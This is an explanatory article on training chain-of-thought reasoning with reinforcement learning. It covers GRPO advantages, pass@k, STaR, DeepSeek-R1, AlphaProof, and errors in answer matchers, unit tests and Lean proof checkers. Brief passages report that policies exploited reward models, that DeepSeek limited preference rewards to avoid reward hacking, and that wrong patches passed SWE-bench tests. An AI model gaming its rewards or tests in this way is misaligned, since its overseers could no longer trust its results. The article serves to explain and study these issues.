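# Chain-of-thought reasoning trained with reinforcement learning, and the rewards it depends on

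## Chain of thought, reinforcement learning and reward: the background

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers can improve this reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and developers then update the model to make the reasoning behind the better attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training language models, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use this method successfully, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it. The reward is the only information the model gets about whether its reasoning was good, so what the model learns depends heavily on what the reward measures and how finely.

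### How a model writes, and why written steps help

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each new token therefore depends on everything before it, including what the model has written.

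In chain-of-thought prompting, a model is given a question preceded by a few solved examples that show their working. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022), showed how much this can improve a model's answers. In one question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and then bought 6 more. When the solved example gave only its answer, the model answered 27. When the example also included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

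Eight such examples in the prompt raised the score of PaLM 540B, then Google's largest language model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The previous best, 55%, came from a model trained specially for the task. Kojima and colleagues found in the same year that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a prompt without examples also raised scores on many benchmarks, though often by less than examples written for the task, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

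Written steps help partly because they give the model more computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a calculation has many stages and each needs the result of the one before, a single pass may not have enough layers to complete it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise. Without a chain of thought, the number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can carry out in sequence. Writing T steps raises that limit to T and lets the transformer compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can.

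They also trained small transformers on both kinds of task. Adding numbers modulo a fixed value splits into parts that a network can compute in parallel, so a shallow network can do it. Composing a long series of permutations seems to have no such shortcut. Networks needed only a few layers for tasks of that kind when they wrote out steps, but without them they needed great depth or failed outright. The length of the chain also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a chain adds little if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input.

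The other reason is that steps break a problem into parts. The apple question becomes two easy sums, and the first result is on the page when the model needs it for the second. Wei and colleagues tested whether writing extra text was enough by itself. They had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots in place of the steps, and it scored 6.4% on GSM8K, against 6.5% with no steps and 14.3% with a real chain of thought. This fits the explanation, since a row of identical dots cannot record an intermediate result. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment that removed the steps instead. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) fell from 20.6% to 5.2% on GSM8K when its trainers taught it to give answers without steps.

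### What a prompt cannot do

A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. It makes some of the texts that the model could already write more likely, so prompting a model that reasons badly produces bad reasoning. Wei and colleagues found that small models imitated the form of the examples but wrote chains of thought that were fluent and illogical. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 3.2% on GSM8K without a chain of thought and 1.6% with one. In the 137-billion-parameter version, about half of a sample of wrong answers came from chains with major errors of understanding or coherence. Increasing model size fixed many such errors. Given the same kind of prompt, PaLM with 540 billion parameters solved a large share of the problems that PaLM with 62 billion had got wrong.

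Current models hardly need the prompt. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that they write out steps unasked because their training data is full of worked solutions. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) not to show any working under any circumstances, but the models still answered at length about a third of the time.

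This complicates measuring how much chain of thought helps. The same team tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode switched off. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score by 2.7 percentage points over asking for the answer alone. The gain was 16.0 points over a version of the answer-only test in which the researchers began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, leaving it no room to reason. Written reasoning still helped this model a lot, but asking for it helped very little, so better reasoning has to come from changing the model.

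### Policy, rollout and reward

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for this. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over the texts it may write. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, chain of thought and answer together. A grader, which may be a fixed program, a trained model or a person, gives each rollout a reward, usually a single number. Training aims to raise the average reward:

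J(θ) = average of r(x, y), over problems x from the training set and rollouts y from the policy

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and r(x, y) for the reward that rollout y receives on problem x. Lambert describes the training cycle as sampling several answers to each of several questions, adjusting the parameters to make the correct answers more likely, and repeating this, often hundreds of times over the same questions. The most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout relative to the others on the same problem.

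With reinforcement learning, nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. This is a large practical advantage, because good worked solutions are expensive to collect in specialised fields. But the reward can only favour some of the policy's own chains of thought over others, so it cannot reinforce a good one if the policy never writes one. This limitation recurs throughout the subject.

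Graders differ in what they base the score on. A verifier bases it on correctness. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and a short program extracts the final answer from the rollout, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the verifier can run the code against tests. Tests for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers might require 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which such a verifier supplies the reward.

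No such program can score an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no single right answer and has to be judged on clarity and completeness. For tasks like this, developers use a reward model, which is a model trained to output a score. They typically train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, so that it scores the preferred response higher. Its score is a prediction of human judgement, so it can be wrong in ways that a comparison with 77 cannot. Older papers call a trained scorer a "verifier", but here the word always means a grader that checks correctness.

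Rewards also differ in where they are given in the rollout. An outcome reward is given once, for the final result, while a process reward is given for individual steps. Suppose a rollout on the apple problem correctly says that 23 − 20 = 3 but then says that 3 + 6 = 10. An outcome reward gives it 0, the same as a rollout that went wrong from the first line, while a process reward can credit the subtraction and mark down only the addition. An outcome reward can also reward faulty reasoning. In one problem that Wei and colleagues examined, 36 penguins were sunbathing, then a third went swimming and another third went into a cave. The model calculated that each of these groups had 12 penguins and gave 12 as the answer, without subtracting either group from 36. That happens to be the number left sunbathing, so an outcome reward would give the rollout full credit.

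### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate p of a problem is the probability that a single rollout solves it. It belongs to a problem and a policy together, and it changes as training changes the policy. A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k rollouts solves the problem. All k rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^k if they are independent, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

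If a problem has a pass rate of 5%, one rollout will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds (pass@20) is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, that chance is only about 2%, and a thousand rollouts are needed to raise it to 63%. If the pass rate is zero, pass@k is zero however large k is.

These numbers determine whether a model can learn anything from a pass-or-fail reward. When some rollouts pass and others fail, the update can use the difference in their rewards. When all of them fail, they earn the same reward, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) states that in GRPO such a group yields no effective learning signal and the optimization stagnates. Yet better reasoning would be most valuable on problems the model almost never solves. This raises the question of what a reward must provide for the model to learn from those problems.

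### A criterion of success and a signal of progress

The reward must supply both a criterion of success, which distinguishes a solution from a failure, and a graded signal of progress, which separates better attempts from worse ones before any attempt succeeds. The two are easy to confuse because a familiar problem often comes with both.

In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) built a puzzle whose answers can be checked perfectly, but the reward they used gives no useful signal of progress. The model receives a string of bits (zeros and ones). For each input bit, it must write a bit of its choice, followed by a check bit. The check bit must be 1 if there is an odd number of ones among the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous check bit, and 0 otherwise. For the first input bit, the previous check bit is set to 0.

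For the input 1, 0, 1, suppose the model chooses 0, 1, 1:

| Input bit | Chosen bit | Previous check bit | Number of ones | Correct check bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A few lines of code can check any output conclusively. But the reward was 1 for a completely correct output and 0.1 for any other output with the right number of bits. With 16 input bits, an output with 15 check bits right and one wrong earned 0.1, the same as an incorrect output of 16 random bits.

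A model that guesses its check bits gets all 16 right once in 2^16 attempts, or 65,536. At 16 rollouts a round, that is one success in about 4,000 rounds. Amani and colleagues first trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 1,024 solved examples, which taught it the format, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward levelled off at 0.1. The model went on producing the right number of bits and did not learn the rule. (It did learn when the researchers showed it part of each solution and asked for the rest.)

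The gap here is in the reward, and a designer could close it for this puzzle. The same checking program could count how many check bits obey the rule and give a fraction of the reward for each, so that an output with fifteen of sixteen correct would score higher than one with nine, long before any output was perfect. Programming tasks offer a similar choice. According to Lambert, trainers commonly give a reward only when every test passes, though some reward in proportion to the number passed. For an unproved mathematical conjecture, it is much less clear what to count. A proof checker can verify a correct proof with certainty but may have no measure of how close a failed attempt came.

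A task can also have a graded signal but no test of correctness. For example, a reward model can rank two explanations of opportunity cost even though no test settles when an explanation is correct. *SARL* (2026) calls the reliance on objective answers and automatic verifiers a bottleneck because it limits the training to fields where such answers exist.

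## How a reward changes a model's reasoning

### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

The simplest way to use a reward is to train only on the attempts that succeeded. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They put a few solved examples in the prompt and had the model write reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. A program kept the attempts whose answer matched the answer key. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on those attempts, adjusting its parameters to make those texts more probable. The fine-tuned model attempted the questions again, its correct attempts became the next training set, and the cycle continued until the scores stopped rising.

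For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, people wrote out the reasoning for only ten examples. GPT-J scored 36.6% with those examples in its prompt and 68.8% after STaR. Fine-tuning it on the answers alone, for every training question, gave 60.0%. On GSM8K, STaR raised the score from 3.1% to 10.1%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers alone.

The reasoning seems to have improved too. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 crowd workers to rank explanations for a sample of them. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the explanation from after training higher. The test was small and preliminary, but it suggests that selecting explanations by their final answers alone can improve the reasoning steps.

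Selecting this way also keeps some bad reasoning. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right one time in five, whatever reasoning the model wrote before it. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the models trained on them performed worse.

Problems that the model never solved added nothing to the training set, so the researchers showed it the correct answers to these problems, asked for reasoning that led to them, and removed the answers from the prompts before training. This raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model thirty times larger that had been fine-tuned on answers without reasoning. On GSM8K, the hints added only 0.5% of the training problems, and the score rose slightly to 10.7%.

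### The policy gradient

Discarding failures approximates the policy gradient, the formula behind most reinforcement learning of language models. The policy, with parameters θ, writes rollout y on problem x with probability π_θ(y | x). The average reward on that problem is the sum of π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y) over all possible rollouts. Training uses the gradient of this sum, written ∇, which is the direction of parameter change that increases the sum fastest.

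The reward for a given text is fixed, so only the probabilities depend on θ. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the result back into an average over rollouts:

∇J(θ) = average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

A trainer can estimate this average by sampling. For each rollout, the software computes the change in parameters that would make that rollout more probable and multiplies it by the reward. A reward of 1 makes the rollout more probable and a reward of 0 contributes nothing, as in STaR. The calculation uses only the number the grader returns, regardless of how the grader arrived at it.

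The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π_θ(y | x) = sum over t of log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is everything the model wrote before it. A single reward for the whole rollout therefore multiplies the term for every token.

Raw rewards give a noisy estimate of how to update the model. If every rollout on an easy problem earns 1, the formula raises the probability of all of them, even though none is better than the others. Trainers therefore subtract the reward they expected on that problem from each rollout's reward and use the difference, called the advantage, instead. Training then makes a rollout more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. The subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all rollouts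 must add up to 1, but it makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, estimates the expected reward with a second network called a value model, which predicts the final reward from the text written so far. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models, gives two reasons to avoid using a value model. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation. The final reward is also hard to predict partway through a long chain of thought, because the model being trained may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

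### Comparing rollouts on one problem

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no value model. It samples a group of rollouts on the same problem and takes their average reward as the expected one. For G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their mean.

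Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at the cafeteria question (23 apples, 20 used, 6 bought) and two of them reach the right answer, 9. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43, about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimate depends on how the software computes the standard deviation. If it divides by seven instead of eight, the advantages become +1.62 and −0.54.

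The balance shifts with the number of successes:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure. (With no successes, every advantage is zero.)

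Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, even if the step it belongs to was wrong. Suppose three of the eight rollouts begin correctly with 23 − 20 = 3, but only one of them reaches 9 and the other two make a mistake in the addition. The other five begin with 23 + 20 = 43. Four of these end at 49, while the fifth corrects the mistake and reaches 9. In that fifth rollout, the tokens of "23 + 20 = 43" receive +1.73. In the two rollouts that got the addition wrong, the tokens of the correct subtraction receive −0.58.

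The errors partly cancel when the updates are added up. The subtraction appears in one success and two failures, for a total of 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +0.58. The mistaken addition appears in one success and four failures, for a total of about −0.58. The group's combined update therefore makes the right first step more likely, even though no grader checked that step. With only eight rollouts, luck could easily have reversed this result, and training depends on such chance effects averaging out over many groups.

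The same arithmetic applies to anything that tends to occur in successful rollouts, including a phrase that contributes nothing to their success. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a given model trait more or less common.

GRPO also limits how much each update changes the policy. Trainers often generate a large batch of rollouts and make several updates from it, so the policy has already changed by the time it learns from the later rollouts. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each advantage by the ratio of the rollout's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. It clips that ratio so that one batch can't move the policy too far. A separate penalty, based on KL divergence, grows as the policy drifts from a reference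 copy. DeepSeek kept this penalty small and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the model move a long way from its starting point.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek ran this loop on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained to predict text. DeepSeek did not fine-tune it on worked solutions before the reinforcement learning, and named the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and deliberately gave no further advice on how to reason.

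Verifiers supplied one reward, for correct answers and working code. A second, with equal weight, was for using the tags. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its data because their correctness was hard to determine. It also used no trained outcome or step reward models for reasoning, because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs.

During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average human competitor's score.

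Responses grew longer throughout the run, until the model was generating hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. Both length and score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The reward did not depend directly on length. A likely explanation is that longer rollouts were right more often, so reinforcing correct rollouts also reinforced long ones. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case of this. A model is trained to find whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using a mixture of short and long chains of thought in which long ones are rare. With reinforcement learning, the model uses the longer responses to learn the task, which next-token prediction alone can learn only with very large amounts of data or computation.

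The content of R1-Zero's reasoning also changed, as the model increasingly checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried other approaches. Its use of "wait" in such passages rose suddenly at one point in training. In one example, an intermediate version was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides and reached a fourth-degree polynomial, then wrote "Wait, wait" and started again from the original equation.

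The model was not shown examples of these habits during reinforcement learning, but it had probably been trained on some earlier. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* states that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including a significant volume of reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The appendix says this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. The run therefore shows that a reward can make such habits common without worked solutions to copy during reinforcement learning, but it is much weaker evidence that the reward created them. Later experiments have tested that question directly.

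R1-Zero was awkward to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, the company started again from the base model and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, many of them correct R1-Zero rollouts that people and another model had rewritten. The result was Dev1.
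2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This gave Dev2. The language reward slightly lowered performance.
3. It sampled more solutions, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on them together with other material such as writing and factual questions. This gave Dev3.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, with verifiers for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It confined the preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

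| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred responses (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The effects of the first two stages are fairly easy to tell apart. Dev1, which had learned only from examples, followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then recovered 15 of those points and barely changed the instruction-following score.

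Developers have since scaled the method up and applied it to much smaller models. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model that could run Python code while it reasoned scored 96.7% on the 2025 AIME, and a 30-billion-parameter one scored 99.2%. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining, much of it to generate rollouts. His example is Beam, a model trained with more than 100 million rollouts, about twenty times as many as R1-Zero.

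### What the chain of thought and the reward each contribute

Without a chain of thought, a model answers the cafeteria question with a single number. A reward can make 9 more likely and 49 less likely, but that is of little use for the next question, which has a different answer. With a chain of thought, the model also makes intermediate choices, such as whether to add or subtract the apples used for lunch and whether to check the result. Many of these choices come up again in other problems, so training a model to check its result more often can help on problems it has never seen.

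The reward selects among these choices without anyone writing solutions. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) directly compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written solutions. The experimenters took versions of a model saved during pretraining and trained them on problems similar to GSM8K. Reinforcement learning alone could match both fine-tuning on worked solutions and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although it used only the model's own attempts and their grades.

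Written solutions may even limit what a model explores. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without them on that hypothesis, since people who write out a solution often omit their checking and second thoughts. The drop from R1-Zero to Dev1 is consistent with the hypothesis, though DeepSeek attributed the drop to the small number of examples.

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples also seem to change a model differently. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) found that fine-tuning altered the parameters more than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did and lowered scores on tests that depend on knowledge. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills, while fine-tuning replaces them with new ones.

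### When an outcome reward finds the right steps

In the cafeteria example, the totals favoured the correct first step because one in three rollouts that began with it succeeded, compared with one in five of the others. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem. The paper models reasoning as a fixed number of steps. At each step, the policy picks one operation from a fixed set, and training changes only how likely it is to pick each one. A verifier checks the final result, and the policy learns only from rollouts that pass, much as in STaR.

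For a given operation at a given step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success | operation chosen) / P(success | operation not chosen)

The rates in the cafeteria example give ρ = (1/3)/(1/5), or about 1.67, for starting with the subtraction. The expected update to the operation's score is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, so it is positive when ρ is above 1 and negative when below 1. The update also shrinks towards zero when the policy almost never or almost always picks the operation, so a good step that the policy rarely takes becomes more common only slowly.

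Training provably finds the correct chain if, throughout training, the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α above zero, and every wrong operation has a ratio below 1. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the chain's length, while the work of searching every combination of steps grows exponentially. Training needs more updates when α is small or when the policy starts with a low probability of picking the correct operation at some step.

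The condition holds for problems in which each mistake lowers the chance of success. For example, if every wrong step halves the chance that the verifier accepts the result, then α is at least 1 for a chain of any length. Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning problems are like this, since language models often recover from an error but do better without one.

The counterexample is a parity puzzle. A hidden rule selects some of d bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the selected bits. The model decides for each bit in turn whether to include it. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time by chance, whether it is wrong about one bit or all of them. A correct decision about one bit therefore helps only if every other decision is correct too. For a policy that starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about one in 524,000 for 20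 bits. The correct chain still has an advantage, but it is so small that the time to learn it grows exponentially with the number of bits.

A weak starting model can slow learning, and it can also make training converge to a poor solution even when a perfect one is available and the verifier makes no mistakes. In another of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the model must write two digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier always accepts 1, 1, accepts 2, 2 only when the prompt is 1, and rejects mixed pairs. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each position, whatever the prompt. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 first is therefore more likely to succeed only when p is above 1/3. If p starts above 1/3, training converges to 1, 1, which always succeeds. If p starts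 below 1/3, training converges to 2, 2, which succeeds half the time.

These results describe a simplified model whose operations never change. Researchers do not yet know how to measure the task-advantage ratio in a real language model or predict it from the base model's behaviour.

### How good the starting model has to be

The theory fits the experimental finding that the same loop works on some models and fails on others. Zelikman and colleagues could not get STaR started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model than GPT-J, even on arithmetic. This was partly because STaR made one attempt per problem in each round and always took the most probable token, so it would usually have missed a solution that the model could write only one time in fifty.

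*Lecture 5*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, puts the threshold much later. It cites several sources for the view that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with models from about 2024 onwards, because earlier ones were not capable enough. The threshold can't depend on size alone. In a course by the machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka, GRPO with eight rollouts per problem raised Qwen3 0.6B, a base model with a tenth of GPT-J's parameters, from 15.2% to 47.4% on 500 competition problems in 50 steps. The figures appear in *Qwen3 0.6B로 평가부터 GRPO, 증류까지 설명하는, 추론 모델을 PyTorch로 직접 만드는 11시간* (2026), a Korean summary of the course. Such a quick gain suggests that pretraining had already supplied much of the ability. These runs can also be fragile. The summary reports that another configuration, which included the KL penalty, fell to 0.4% by step 100.

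A model that scores higher before reinforcement learning doesn't always train better. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on solutions that used Python, then started reinforcement learning from versions saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes through that data. After one pass, the model called Python often but used it badly. Reinforcement learning amplified this misuse, and training collapsed. The version from eight passes trained stably. The version from 16 passes solved more problems at the outset, but its training also collapsed, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the fine-tuning solutions.

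Developers now deliberately prepare models for reinforcement learning. Lambert describes a phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model trains on high-quality text and reasoning traces, and he calls it crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well. He adds that it is unclear whether a base model with minimal chain-of-thought ability still exists, even inside the laboratories, which makes the R1-Zero experiment hard to repeat cleanly.

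## Deciding what counts as solved

The update uses only the number the verifier returns, so during training a problem counts as solved whenever the verifier accepts the answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. A verifier can reject a correct rollout (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Answer matchers, unit tests and proof checkers are prone to these errors in different ways.

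### Matching the answer

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a rollout, puts it and a reference answer into a standard form, and compares the two as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions. Each comparison takes almost no compute. Most of the effort goes into working out the reference answer beforehand.

The matcher doesn't check the reasoning, so it would pass the faulty solution to the penguin problem. When matchers misjudge final answers, they mostly reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are right, but the matchers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of right answers.

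A checker's settings greatly affect which answers it accepts. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

### Running tests

For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This takes more work than matching an answer, because each rollout's program needs a safe place to run and someone has to write the tests.

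Tests miss any behaviour they don't exercise. A program that returns 55 when the input is 10, and otherwise returns its input unchanged, would pass all three Fibonacci tests mentioned earlier. Real test suites have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix bugs in real software. For 28.5% of a sample of its tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests even though it was known to be wrong.

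Adding tests helps, but new tests can be wrong too. MBPP is a set of short Python problems. Among programs that passed its original tests but failed an extended set, only about half were wrong on inspection. Of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong solutions or rejecting correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it.

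### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a language in which people can write both a theorem and its proof as code. The verifier passes the formal statement and the proof to Lean's kernel, the core program that checks whether the proof establishes the statement. This check needs no answer key and covers every step of the argument, whereas a person or another model has to judge a proof written in ordinary language. The main drawback is that someone has to translate the problem into Lean and the model has to write its proof there.

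The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and found many mismatches. The formal version of one linear algebra exercise omitted the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which the result needs. Another problem had contradictory assumptions, which made its proof trivial because anything follows from a contradiction.

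Lean's arithmetic causes subtler errors. In the natural numbers, Lean defines both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0. The claim that (a − b) + b = a holds for all integers, but it becomes false if a translator declares a and b as natural numbers, because (2 − 3) + 3 is then 3.

Automated checks on about 10,000 problems, in 13 versions of the five collections, raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them the software could certify a fault, such as a counterexample or impossible assumptions. These figures are not error rates, since some warnings are false alarms and several versions share the same problems. (Faults in the software around the kernel can also let a bad proof through, as at least three proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed before Lean's developers fixed the bug.)

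### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was trained against an exact criterion. Its network has 3 billion parameters and works in Lean instead of writing a chain of thought in English. The network reads the current state of a proof and proposes tactics, short commands that advance the proof by a step. It also estimates how many steps remain, and a search program uses both outputs to explore possible proofs. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. The network learns only from proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified, and training discards failed attempts, much as in STaR.

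People had formalised far too few problems for this, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate more of them into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), compared with about 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning run.

To improve the translator, the team used problems that experts had already formalised. AlphaProof tried to prove that the translator's statement was equivalent to the expert's. When it succeeded, the team added the translator's reasoning to its training data. The final translator correctly formalised only 60% of 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), including 81.3% of those in algebra and 33.3% of those in combinatorics.

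Training could tolerate these mistakes because a mistranslated statement is still a precise claim that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and it can learn from the steps of any valid proof. But proving a mistranslated statement doesn't solve the original problem, so experts translated the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 IMO by hand. Some of these asked for an answer as well as a proof. For those, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones.

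AlphaProof proved three of the five, including that year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of extra training on variants of the problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42, one point below a gold medal. People had to check that AlphaProof was proving the right statements, but they didn't have to judge whether its proofs were valid.

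### What a wrong verdict does to the update

This example reuses the eight rollouts on the cafeteria question, two of which are correct. The table gives the advantages when the verifier makes no errors, when it rejects one correct rollout, and when it accepts one wrong rollout.

| Verifier | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
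| No errors | +1.73 (2 rollouts) | – | – | −0.58 (6) |
| One false negative | +2.65 (1) | −0.38 (1) | – | −0.38 (6) |
| One false positive | +1.29 (2) | – | +1.29 (1) | −0.77 (5) |

With the false negative, training makes one correct rollout less probable and reinforces the other more strongly. The advantages of the two correct rollouts add up to +2.27 instead of +3.46, so training still favours correct reasoning, but less strongly. With the false positive, training reinforces a wrong rollout exactly as much as the correct ones.

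False positives and false negatives differ most on hard problems. If all eight rollouts are wrong, a perfect verifier gives each an advantage of zero, so the group doesn't update the model. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, and the group has no correct rollout to offset it.

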